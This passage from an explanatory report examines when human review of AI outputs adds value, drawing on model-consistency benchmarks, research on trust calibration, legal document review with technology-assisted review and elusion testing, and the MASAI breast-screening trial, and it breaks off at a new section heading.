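| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial tasks | Vision |
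|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

The last four columns use the stricter standard of 16 correct attempts. They are based on fairly few sets, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemini 4 Carbon on vision runs from 57 to 82 per cent. But a lender that used this model to read both typed figures and photographed payslips would have good reason to treat the two differently. If it trusted the model for both, it would miss errors in the photographs, and if it trusted the model for neither, it would waste time checking the typed figures.

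Reviewers may check the wrong outputs if they focus on those a person would find difficult. The people tested did worst on the maths and language questions and best on the visual ones, while the models showed the reverse order. Across 19 narrower types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

A mistake on one question is also a poor predictor of mistakes on similar questions. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 80.5 per cent of the sets, close to the 77.4 per cent expected if failures on the four variants were independent. Running the software several times and comparing the answers would find only some of the problems. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on complete sets came from inconsistent answers to the same question. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, where the answers might all be the same.

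A change of settings can also invalidate a decision to trust a model. When the researchers reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its score on complete maths sets fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while its vision score fell by only 3.1 points. An organisation that approved the model and later reduced its reasoning to save money would be using a system quite different from the one it approved.

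These error rates are a poor guide to office work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and few businesses need 16 correct answers in a row. The unevenness of the errors is more relevant than their overall rate.

### Objections to calibrated trust

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that calibrating trust makes sense only for well-defined problems. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy, but nobody asked the important question of whether to look for the shortest path at all. They argue that measuring trust against accuracy assumes a correct answer and a fixed goal, and "flattens" the decision into whether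 to trust or not.

This is a reasonable complaint about a good deal of research, but it affects only part of a review department's work. Someone can look up whether an applicant's income matches the payslip, so matching reliance to reliability works there. But the lender cannot settle whether its criteria are fair, or whether a loan is good for the borrower, by sending more drafts to a reviewer. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but they object that researchers apply it elsewhere without checking that its assumptions hold.

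Others doubt that anyone is measuring calibration properly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Trust and reliance can differ, as they do for the overworked loan officer. Counting how often people agree with the AI is no better, because someone who accepts every draft from accurate software will usually be right without using any judgement.

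The studies also define appropriate reliance in different ways. Seven reported that attempts to improve it helped, five reported harm, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so most of this evidence does not come from people who review decisions for a living.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, found that people had trouble distinguishing their trust in an AI prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy. The researchers showed 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, and participants gave much the same answers to all three questions. Their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising because they never saw the true diagnoses. It improved only when the researchers had warned them beforehand that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotation, could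 greatly alter the AI's output, and this improvement appeared only in ratings of individual cases.

The best reply to these criticisms is that an organisation can set its threshold from the results of planted errors and audit samples instead of relying on how much reviewers trust the software. The policy can then be well calibrated even if individual reviewers trust the software too much or too little. Managers can still overreact to a single bad case when they set the threshold, which is a reason to agree in advance on the rule for changing it.

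### The case for a simple rule

A yes-or-no rule is also easier to follow and to audit than a threshold. Benk and Sokol draw on work by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who described how people adopt rules before a situation arises so that they have less to think about when it does. A new employee can follow the rule "a person signs every refusal" on the first day. An auditor can test compliance by looking for signatures, whereas judging a threshold requires data on error rates and someone who can interpret them.

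A simple rule such as "review every refusal" is also harder to erode than a threshold. A manager with a backlog can raise a threshold slightly to remove a few drafts from the queue. If the queue shrinks by 5 per cent a month, it will be 46 per cent smaller after a year, although no single change looked drastic. Under the simple rule, a manager can't make an exception without openly breaking it.

However, the rule is better at ensuring that reviewers sign drafts than that they read them carefully, because the records look the same either way. If a threshold is loosened, an auditor can see that fewer drafts reach a person, but a decline in reviewers' attention goes unnoticed unless the organisation tests them.

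Simple rules therefore work best for narrow classes of output that staff have time to review properly. The lender might require a person to decide every refusal above a certain sum and use a risk score for the rest. This form of selective review applies a fixed rule to one part of the output, and keeps most of the clarity of the yes-or-no answer where a mistake would do the most harm.

### How trust in a system differs from trust in a tool

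The users discussed so far, such as loan officers and doctors, see many outputs and can check whether some of them were right. A borrower usually sees only the decision on their own application, so they cannot calibrate their trust in the software. They may not even know that the lender uses any.

Borrowers' systemic trust, meaning their confidence in the lender as a whole, has to rest on things they can observe or have heard about, such as whether a person is involved, whether they can appeal, and whether the lender has had bad press. The two kinds of trust can differ, as when loan officers think poorly of the software but borrowers are content because the borrowers assume the officers are checking it.

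### Whether a reviewer makes decisions more acceptable

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review article for general readers, describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same software to plan treatment. One applies the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them. The article reports strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human takes part, but only limited evidence that the human reduces errors.

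People value a human reviewer for more than catching mistakes. They expect a person to consider their circumstances and show empathy. They think they could ask a person for an explanation, or persuade them to change the decision. They also want somebody to be accountable. A reviewer who has no authority to change the software's output, or who cannot explain it, provides none of this but may still reassure patients.

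In-Mind also gives an example of why review may not improve accuracy. Suppose the software diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80 per cent correctly. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 100 patients, the doctor alone will be right in 8 cases and the software alone in 18. A doctor who overrules the software at every disagreement reduces the number of correct diagnoses from 90 to 80. Review helps only if the doctor can tell the 8 cases from the 18.

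In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the share of participants who chose the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust its estimate, and they felt more confident in their answers. But their answers became slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when nobody could make changes. Reviewers are supposed to catch serious errors, but participants adjusted 60 per cent of the estimates with large errors and 64 per cent of those with small errors, and they made smaller changes to the worst estimates.

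The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants had no expertise and no information that the model lacked. They were also choosing a tool for their own use, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who are subject to a decision. Even so, most participants thought that a human should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75, and over 30 per cent chose 100.

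In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements. The public may therefore think a human reviewer provides an independent second opinion when that opinion is partly copied from the AI system.

Factors other than human involvement also make automated decisions acceptable, and some may matter more. Horvath, James and colleagues (2025), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, studied how people in the UK judge the use of AI to process permit applications, including immigration visas. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare services that differ in several features at once. According to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of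 fairness*, human input raised acceptance, but the technology's cost and accuracy seemed to have a stronger influence. An agency could then hope to win people over by publishing good results, though evidence from medicine is less encouraging.

### Patients and AI that reads scans alone

Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,534 patients at an Irish breast clinic, about half of whom had come because of a symptom. Only 10 per cent agreed to an AI tool reading their mammogram alone, and 67 per cent objected, but 61 per cent agreed to a radiologist and an AI tool reading it together. Two-thirds would prefer a radiologist even if the AI were more accurate.

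In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) found even less support at a screening clinic in Texas. Of 518 participants, 4 per cent were comfortable with AI reading their scan alone, and 71 per cent preferred it as a second reader. A majority, 57 per cent, would wait between several hours and a few days for a radiologist's review, while 20 per cent wanted the AI's result immediately.

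Doubts about accuracy do not fully explain these answers. Only 26 per cent of the Texas participants thought AI was worse than a radiologist at detecting cancer, while 43 per cent thought it was about the same and 15 per cent thought it was better. Yet 89 per cent wanted a radiologist to check an abnormality the AI found, and only 51 per cent wanted the AI to check a radiologist's finding.

Both surveys asked about hypothetical arrangements. Only 15 per cent of the women screened at the Texas clinic took part, although they resembled the others in age and ethnicity. Three-quarters of the participants knew little or nothing about AI, and opinions may change as people become used to it.

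Women's views on AI in breast cancer screening differ between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a Swedish study that found strong support even for AI reading mammograms on its own, though women there placed the most trust in doctors and AI working together. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that most of the women interviewed wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any help from AI.

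The Serbian study also describes a British survey that comes closest to testing opinion on selective review. Women of screening age gave the most support to AI as a reading aid or as a replacement for one of two readers, and the least to AI in triage, where software sorts the scans and so influences which ones get a radiologist's attention. *Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises an Italian survey in which 90 per cent of women thought AI could help identify cases for further investigation, but 94 per cent wanted radiologists always to give their own reading. Women may welcome software that adds a check and resist software that removes one, which would fit both surveys. Selective review can do either, depending on whether it replaces no review or full manual review.

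Some people also accept or reject an arrangement they have misunderstood. *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* describes women who thought AI would replace the staff who take the images, when the proposal was only for AI to read them. The authors argue that screening services must clear up such misunderstandings to keep women's trust and obtain valid consent.

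### When confidence depends on a check that nobody makes

Selective review saves the lender 900 of its 1,000 hours because nobody reads 9,000 of the drafts. If borrowers are confident in the lender because they believe that an officer reads every application, they are mistaken, and the lender can keep both their confidence and the saving as long as they do not find out.

A token reviewer would preserve the appearance of oversight at lower cost. In-Mind calls the resulting trust unwarranted, and notes that the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, also mentions the danger that overseers rely on AI too much. The alternative is to tell people how the process works, which also carries a risk.

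Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how about 1,200 people in the UK reacted to descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some descriptions involved only human officials. In others, AI did routine work efficiently, and some of these added a paragraph saying that officials could no longer manage without the AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

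The efficient AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but people's sense that they were losing control also rose by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Each of the three drawbacks pushed trust below the level for human officials. The drawbacks raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4, compared with 4.14 for human officials, and between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

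The researchers call the danger "failure by success". The benefits of automation are visible early, so an institution gains trust and automates more. The public becomes aware of the drawbacks only after the institution depends on the system. This could happen to a lender that moves to selective review, which might make decisions faster at first but face awkward questions later about the drafts nobody read.

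The lender can work on what people objected to in this experiment by keeping enough trained officers to take over if the software fails, letting a person with real authority hear every appeal, and publishing the error rates from its audits. Wuttke and colleagues did not test whether such measures would restore trust or compare full manual review with selective review. Their participants also learned about the drawbacks from a calm paragraph in a survey. Borrowers are more likely to learn after a wrong refusal, when they already have a reason to be angry, that nobody read their application.

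## Legal document review: reading everything against reading what software selects

In a large lawsuit, unlike in lending, the people affected by selective review often know that nobody read most of the files, and they can ask a judge to have the unread ones tested. Each side must search its own records for documents relevant to the dispute and give them to the other side, which American lawyers call discovery. A company may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but it may not withhold an email just because it looks bad.

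Full manual review of a large document collection is rarely feasible. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues calculate in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* that one person reading 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million. US court rules require a complete response but also limit the search to what is proportionate to the case, so lawyers have long had to leave documents unread.

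Lawyers used to choose what to read mainly by keyword search. In 1985 Blair and Maron asked lawyers and paralegals to search until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20 per cent, as Grossman and Cormack (2020) recount in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. But 79 per cent of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may have reassured them, because people who see mostly relevant documents get no sign of the ones they are missing.

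### How the software chooses what people read

Technology-assisted review uses software that learns from reviewers' decisions. In its most common form, called continuous active learning, the work goes like this:

1. Lawyers label a few documents as relevant or irrelevant. In the Irish lawsuit that O'Halloran and colleagues studied, they started with at least five of each.
2. The software learns which features distinguish the two groups and gives every unread document a score for how likely it is to be relevant.
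3. Reviewers read the documents with the highest scores and label each one.
4. The software retrains on the new labels and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. Reviewers repeat steps 3 and 4 until few relevant documents appear. The Irish barristers stopped when fewer than 5 per cent of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

At that stopping point, reviewers read more than 20 documents for each relevant one they find. The rule therefore sets how much reading it is worth doing to find another relevant document, much as a break-even error rate sets a similar trade-off for a lender.

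Documents that score too low stay with their owner unread, and reviewers may wrongly reject some they do read. As with the lender's filter and reviewers, the two rates multiply, so if each stage keeps 85 per cent of the relevant documents it receives, the other side gets 72 per cent of them. Grossman and Cormack point out that adding a keyword search beforehand that also keeps 85 per cent cuts the final figure to 61 per cent.

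How the software selects documents also matters. O'Halloran and colleagues had barristers review the same requests with two tools. One always presented the highest-scoring documents, while the other filled 30 per cent of its queue with uncertain or random ones to broaden its training. The first found a larger share of the relevant documents on all six requests where the researchers checked both tools, at less than half the average cost per relevant document. Grossman and Cormack, who developed the first tool, were among the researchers.

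### The 2011 comparison with full manual review

The best-known evidence for selective review is *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). It uses data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event run by the US standards agency. Eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents relevant to seven invented requests. A senior lawyer defined what counted as relevant to each request.

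To score the teams, the organisers had people read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. The teams could appeal against any label they disagreed with, and the senior lawyer made the final decision. Grossman and Cormack realised they could score the original human labels against the same final decisions to estimate how well those reviewers would have done if they had read everything.

They compared the reviewers with two teams on five requests. Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo handled four of the requests with active learning. H5, a commercial firm, handled the fifth with a large set of search rules that experts wrote and refined.

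| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall: selective | Recall: manual | Precision: selective | Precision: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | Mostly law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Mostly law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
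| Football and gambling on it | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The two teams read an average of 1.9 per cent of the collection per request. Their advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance. Their average recall did not differ to a statistically significant degree, although it was much higher on two requests. The study therefore supports the claim that selective review found at least about as many relevant documents and far fewer irrelevant ones, with about a fiftieth of the reading.

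Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged 65 per cent of the rejections to be plain mistakes, such as rejecting a message about a morning of shredding when the search was for evidence of document destruction. They attributed another 31 per cent to misreading the instructions and considered only 4 per cent debatable.

### Objections and a corrected calculation

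Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, argued that courts and software sellers had concluded too much from these results. Their main objection was that Waterloo's team had read every document it submitted, so nobody can tell how much of the high precision came from the algorithm. This is a good argument against removing the reviewers, but a weaker one against selective review, which keeps reviewers and only reduces what they read.

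They also objected that Grossman and Cormack had picked two of the strongest teams. Grossman and Cormack had said openly that they chose the teams most likely to show that selective review can do better than manual review. Across all 24 submissions from the eleven teams, average recall was 41.4 per cent, below the manual reviewers' 59.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because that average covers two additional requests and one team deliberately varied how much effort it put in. But it does show that buying software labelled for selective review does not guarantee good results.

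The use of law students is a less convincing objection. Manual recall was 76 and 80 per cent on the two requests where students did most of the reading, but 25 and 37 per cent on two of the three requests the professionals handled. Inexperience cannot explain the worst results, since they came from the professionals. The requests differed in difficulty, so the figures don't prove that students are better.

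The scoring method raises a more serious problem. Teams won about 90 per cent of their appeals on average, and the original reviewers had no chance to defend their labels. The organisers had sampled only a small share of the documents that no team selected, so each label in that sample stood for many documents, and one successful appeal could carry up to 150 times the weight of another. Keeling and colleagues cite the information scientist William Webber, who found that without this weighting the students' precision on one request rose from 5 to 41 per cent, so the size of the precision gap is doubtful. But the reviewers' sample contained a higher share of relevant documents than the whole collection, and people miss more when targets are rare, so reading all 836,165 documents might have produced worse recall than the study estimated.

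Keeling and colleagues then used a real case to compare handing over everything the software selected with having reviewers check the selection first. They reported that the check raised precision from 80.69 to 96.4 per cent and lowered recall by less than three percentage points.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, found that those figures were wrong. They also noted that both arrangements were forms of technology-assisted review, so neither tested full manual review. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) admitted the miscalculation in a second article, also called *Humans Against the Machines*, and published corrected data. In a sample of 1,602 selected documents, experts judged 355 to be irrelevant. The reviewers had removed 161 of these, but also 57 relevant documents. Precision rose from 77.8 to 86.0 per cent,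 and recall fell from 75 to 71.6 per cent.

So the check caught fewer than half of the software's false alarms and wrongly rejected almost 5 per cent of its correct selections. It may still have been worthwhile, since the company handed over about four million documents and did not want to disclose hundreds of thousands of irrelevant ones, some of them sensitive. In their reply, Keeling and colleagues said they had never claimed to prove the absolute superiority of human review, although the first article was subtitled as a reaffirmation of that superiority.

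Recall counts every relevant document equally, but a single email may decide a case. Keeling and colleagues reported that software was unreliable at finding the documents that lawyers later used in depositions and at trial, and Grossman and Cormack's reply did not dispute this point.

### The 2026 Redgrave case study

Robert Keeling, those articles' lead author, has since run a comparison in which the software performed better. In June 2026 he and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a case study of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence about compliance with, or violation of, federal rules on marketing and controlled substances. A mention of opioid sales was not enough.

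One workflow used a generative AI tool, aiR for Review, to label each document according to written instructions. In the other, a managed review, 24 reviewers labelled documents in the order set by an active learning system. Relativity makes both the AI tool and the active learning system. To measure the results, an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the other labels and found 73 relevant ones.

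The AI tool identified 87.7 per cent of these, compared with 64.4 per cent for the managed review. Its precision was lower, at 28.6 per cent against 39.2 per cent. According to Keeling's account on Relativity's website, *Results Are In*, the AI workflow took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time and the managed review about 1,123 hours.

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that these recall figures are not comparable, for three reasons.

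The two workflows had different tasks. Under the managed review, a document counted only if the software selected it and a reviewer then agreed that it was relevant. Under the AI workflow, everything the tool selected counted. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same rule for both:

| Rule | Generative AI tool | Active learning system |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer must agree with the selection | 59.5% | 64.4% |
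| Everything the software selects counts | 87.7% | 97.2% |

The expert, the reviewers and the person who wrote the AI's instructions also had different ideas of relevance. The AI may score high only because its instructions happened to match the expert's view.

Finally, the workflows balanced recall and precision differently. Based on projections from the sample, the AI tool would hand over about 10,000 documents and the managed review about 5,400. Whether the extra relevant documents justify the extra irrelevant ones depends on the case.

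The second row of the table makes active learning look better than it should, because the system had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents by the time reviewers stopped. Cormack and Grossman accept that producing so many would probably be disproportionate. As a better comparison, they offer a version of their own method trained on only 2,000 of the reviewers' labels, which roughly matched the AI tool. They have an interest in that result, as Relativity does in the other one, and all the results come from one collection and one set of AI instructions.

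Using the AI tool still takes less labour under the reanalysis. If reviewers read the roughly 10,000 documents it selected, at the managed team's pace of 30 to 40 an hour, they would need another 250 to 340 hours, much less than 1,123. But they would also reject some relevant documents, which would lower the tool's recall to 59.5 per cent.

### Reviewers are not a gold standard

Human reviewers caused most of the managed review's misses. Of the 73 documents the expert judged relevant, the active learning system showed reviewers about 71, and they accepted 47. Over the whole collection, reviewers rejected 34 per cent of the documents the expert judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of those the reviewers had marked relevant.

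Researchers measure this kind of disagreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both people call relevant divided by the number at least one of them calls relevant. If one reviewer picks four documents and another picks three, and two are the same, they have picked five different documents and the overlap is 2/5, or 40 per cent. The overlap between the expert and the Redgrave reviewers was 32 per cent. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier figures of 16 to 35 per cent for pairs of professional reviews, and 60 to 81 per cent for one expert who judged the same documents twice.

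Because of this, a review's measured accuracy can depend more on who decides the correct answers than on the review method. In a study published in 2010, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams reread 5,000 documents from a corporate merger. The first team's recall was 49 per cent when measured against what the original lawyers had produced, but 77 per cent against a standard in which a senior lawyer settled the two teams' disagreements. The original lawyers had reviewed everything by hand, so a company that treated full manual review as the truth would have counted some of this team's correct decisions as errors.

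The Redgrave expert later reviewed 151 documents that he had rejected but the AI tool had selected. With the tool's reasons in front of him, he changed 10 of his decisions to relevant. Keeling presents this as a benefit of combining people with AI, but Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, is more sceptical. If the ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12 per cent. If they were wrong, the tool's fluent explanations had led him into errors. No second expert checked the changes, and nobody showed him reasons to reject documents he had accepted, so the study cannot show whether he was correcting mistakes or deferring to the tool, which is known as automation bias.

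### Testing the documents nobody read

When a selective review stops, lawyers usually run an elusion test, which estimates what the review missed by sampling the unread documents. Suppose reviewers have found 800 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 unread. They read a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 3 relevant ones, a rate of 0.2 per cent. At that rate, about 200 of the 100,000 are relevant, so the review found 800 of about 1,000 relevant documents, a recall of about 80 per cent.

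Three relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate. A sample of this size could contain 3 if the discarded pile held as few as about 40 relevant documents or as many as about 580, so the 95 per cent range for recall runs from roughly 58 to 95 per cent. If the lawyers read 6,000 documents and found 12 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 80 per cent, but the range would narrow to about 70 to 89 per cent. Lawyers who report only "80 per cent" omit that the smaller test is consistent with both a poor review and an excellent one.

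A larger sample does nothing about the second weakness, which is that an elusion test checks only the software's discards. It takes for granted that reviewers labelled everything they read correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
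| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last sample and gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76 per cent. With all three samples, the estimate is that the review found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37 per cent. People had read and wrongly rejected most of the relevant documents that the review missed.

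The Redgrave managed review had the same problem. Its own elusion test found no relevant documents among the discards, and the system reported 100 per cent recall, but the expert's sample indicated recall of 64 per cent. Cameron adds that the reviewers' wrong rejections went back into the software as training data.

Reviewers who check the discarded documents may also know that they are expected to find nothing relevant. In the Irish case, O'Halloran and colleagues compared elusion tests of the commercial tool with a broader, blind test. Recall figures from the elusion tests were 16 to 36 percentage points higher on five requests and 14 points lower on a sixth, which the researchers do not dwell on. The choice of reviewer mattered just as much. On one request, the original reviewer's reading of the elusion sample implied 91 per cent recall, while an independent reviewer's implied 40 per cent.

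The researchers propose replacing the elusion test with blind validation. Lawyers draw random samples from the documents marked relevant, those marked irrelevant and those never read, and mix them. An independent reviewer labels them without knowing which group each came from. The lawyers then weight the results by the size of each group, as in the table above. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues go further in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), placing blind assessments within the review itself so that the review can be compared with full manual review on equal terms.

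Blind validation still depends on one person's idea of relevance, and it requires more reading (3,000 documents in the ACEDS example). But it measures how well the software and the reviewers perform together, which the other side needs to know.

### How courts and opponents came to accept it

Judge Andrew Peck gave the first US court approval of technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). His reasons included the parties' agreement to use it, the volume of documents, the cost and the openness of the proposed process. He also considered it better than the alternatives, keyword search and reading everything. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* reproduces the passage where he cites their 2011 study and describes the goal as higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

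Keeling and colleagues argue that Peck relied too heavily on that study, and that enthusiasts then exaggerated his decision by reporting that he had ordered the use of the software. He was more cautious, and when the defendant wanted to limit its review to 40,000 documents in advance, he refused to set a cut-off until results were available. Courts in Ireland, England and Australia approved the method in 2015 and 2016.

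The law requires only a reasonable search, so no one had to believe the software was perfect to accept it. Few large litigants could afford to read every document, and the realistic alternative to the software was often keyword search. An opponent could also negotiate over the process and demand evidence about what the search had missed.

Judges have since become stricter about that evidence. In a 2018 order in a price-fixing case over broiler chickens, Grossman, as court-appointed special master, required samples from all three groups of documents. According to an ACEDS article, courts have followed this model in lawsuits over insulin prices and over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, rejecting defendants' proposals to rely on elusion tests alone. The article is by someone who has advised the plaintiffs in both cases. In the insulin case, the judge said she was reluctant to impose an opponent's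 test on the party doing the search, but she found that the defendant had not shown that its own test was reasonable.

Generative AI has not yet gained the same acceptance. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) noted that no authority had declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents are relevant. In England, where technology-assisted review is already mainstream, the Law Gazette reports that a working group is considering whether to add a guide to good AI practice to the court's disclosure rules.

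## Breast screening: two readers, one reader or none

Lawyers have to sample discarded documents to find out what a review missed, but breast screening programmes can also find out by waiting. A cancer that radiologists overlook on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, often grows until the woman or her doctor notices it.

European programmes usually use double reading, in which two radiologists look at each woman's images independently. If they disagree, they discuss the case or a colleague decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. If each reader caught 70 per cent of the visible cancers and their misses were independent, the pair would catch 91 per cent. In practice the second reader probably adds less, because both are likely to miss the same faint signs. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over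 single reading and rate the evidence as moderately certain.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The others were too faint to see or had not begun to grow. In a randomised trial, about the same number of new, fast-growing cancers should appear in each group, so a large difference in interval cancers reflects what each reading method missed.

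Counting the cancers found at screening is quicker but can mislead, because some of them would never have harmed the woman. Finding these is called overdiagnosis. A programme could find many harmless cancers, miss dangerous ones and still report a higher detection rate. Counting interval cancers would reveal the problem, but only after about two years, and it would still leave out missed cancers that grow slowly enough to be found at the next screening.

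### MASAI: from two readers to one

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support, and later excluded 19 of them. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

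*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a 44.2 per cent reduction in reading workload. Sending every examination to a single reader would have reduced it by 50 per cent, so only a small share can have gone to two readers. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), and the underlying counts are in ecancer's report.

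| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity, which lawyers would call recall, is the share of these cancers that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not call back.

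The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes more from extra detection than from fewer interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, as the standard-reading group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these may be cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening, and finding them earlier would be a benefit. Others may reflect overdiagnosis or chance. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

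### Why the trial does not establish "12 per cent fewer"

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20 per cent, so the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion.

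At the standard group's rate, 100,000 women would have 176 interval cancers. The trial's results are compatible with between about 62 fewer and about 32 more under AI-supported reading. A programme that considers 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women a small increase can therefore be fairly confident that the change will not make its results much worse.

The claimed 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers comes from the same ratio, 0.88, and could be due to chance. If AI made no difference, the 175 cases would fall at random between two groups of almost equal size, and a gap of 11 or more would occur about four times in ten (the trial's p-value was 0.41). The 12 per cent figure appeared in AusDoc's headline and ecancer's report, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes a radiologist who called the reduction clinically relevant.

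Twelve per cent is still the best single estimate, and the true reduction could be larger. But a trial would need about eleven times as many women to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a 12 per cent reduction.

The same caution applies to reports of 27 per cent fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes. The counts were 43 and 59, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than one time in ten. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

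The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Programmes with less experienced staff may lose more when they remove the second reader.

### AITIC: from two readers to none

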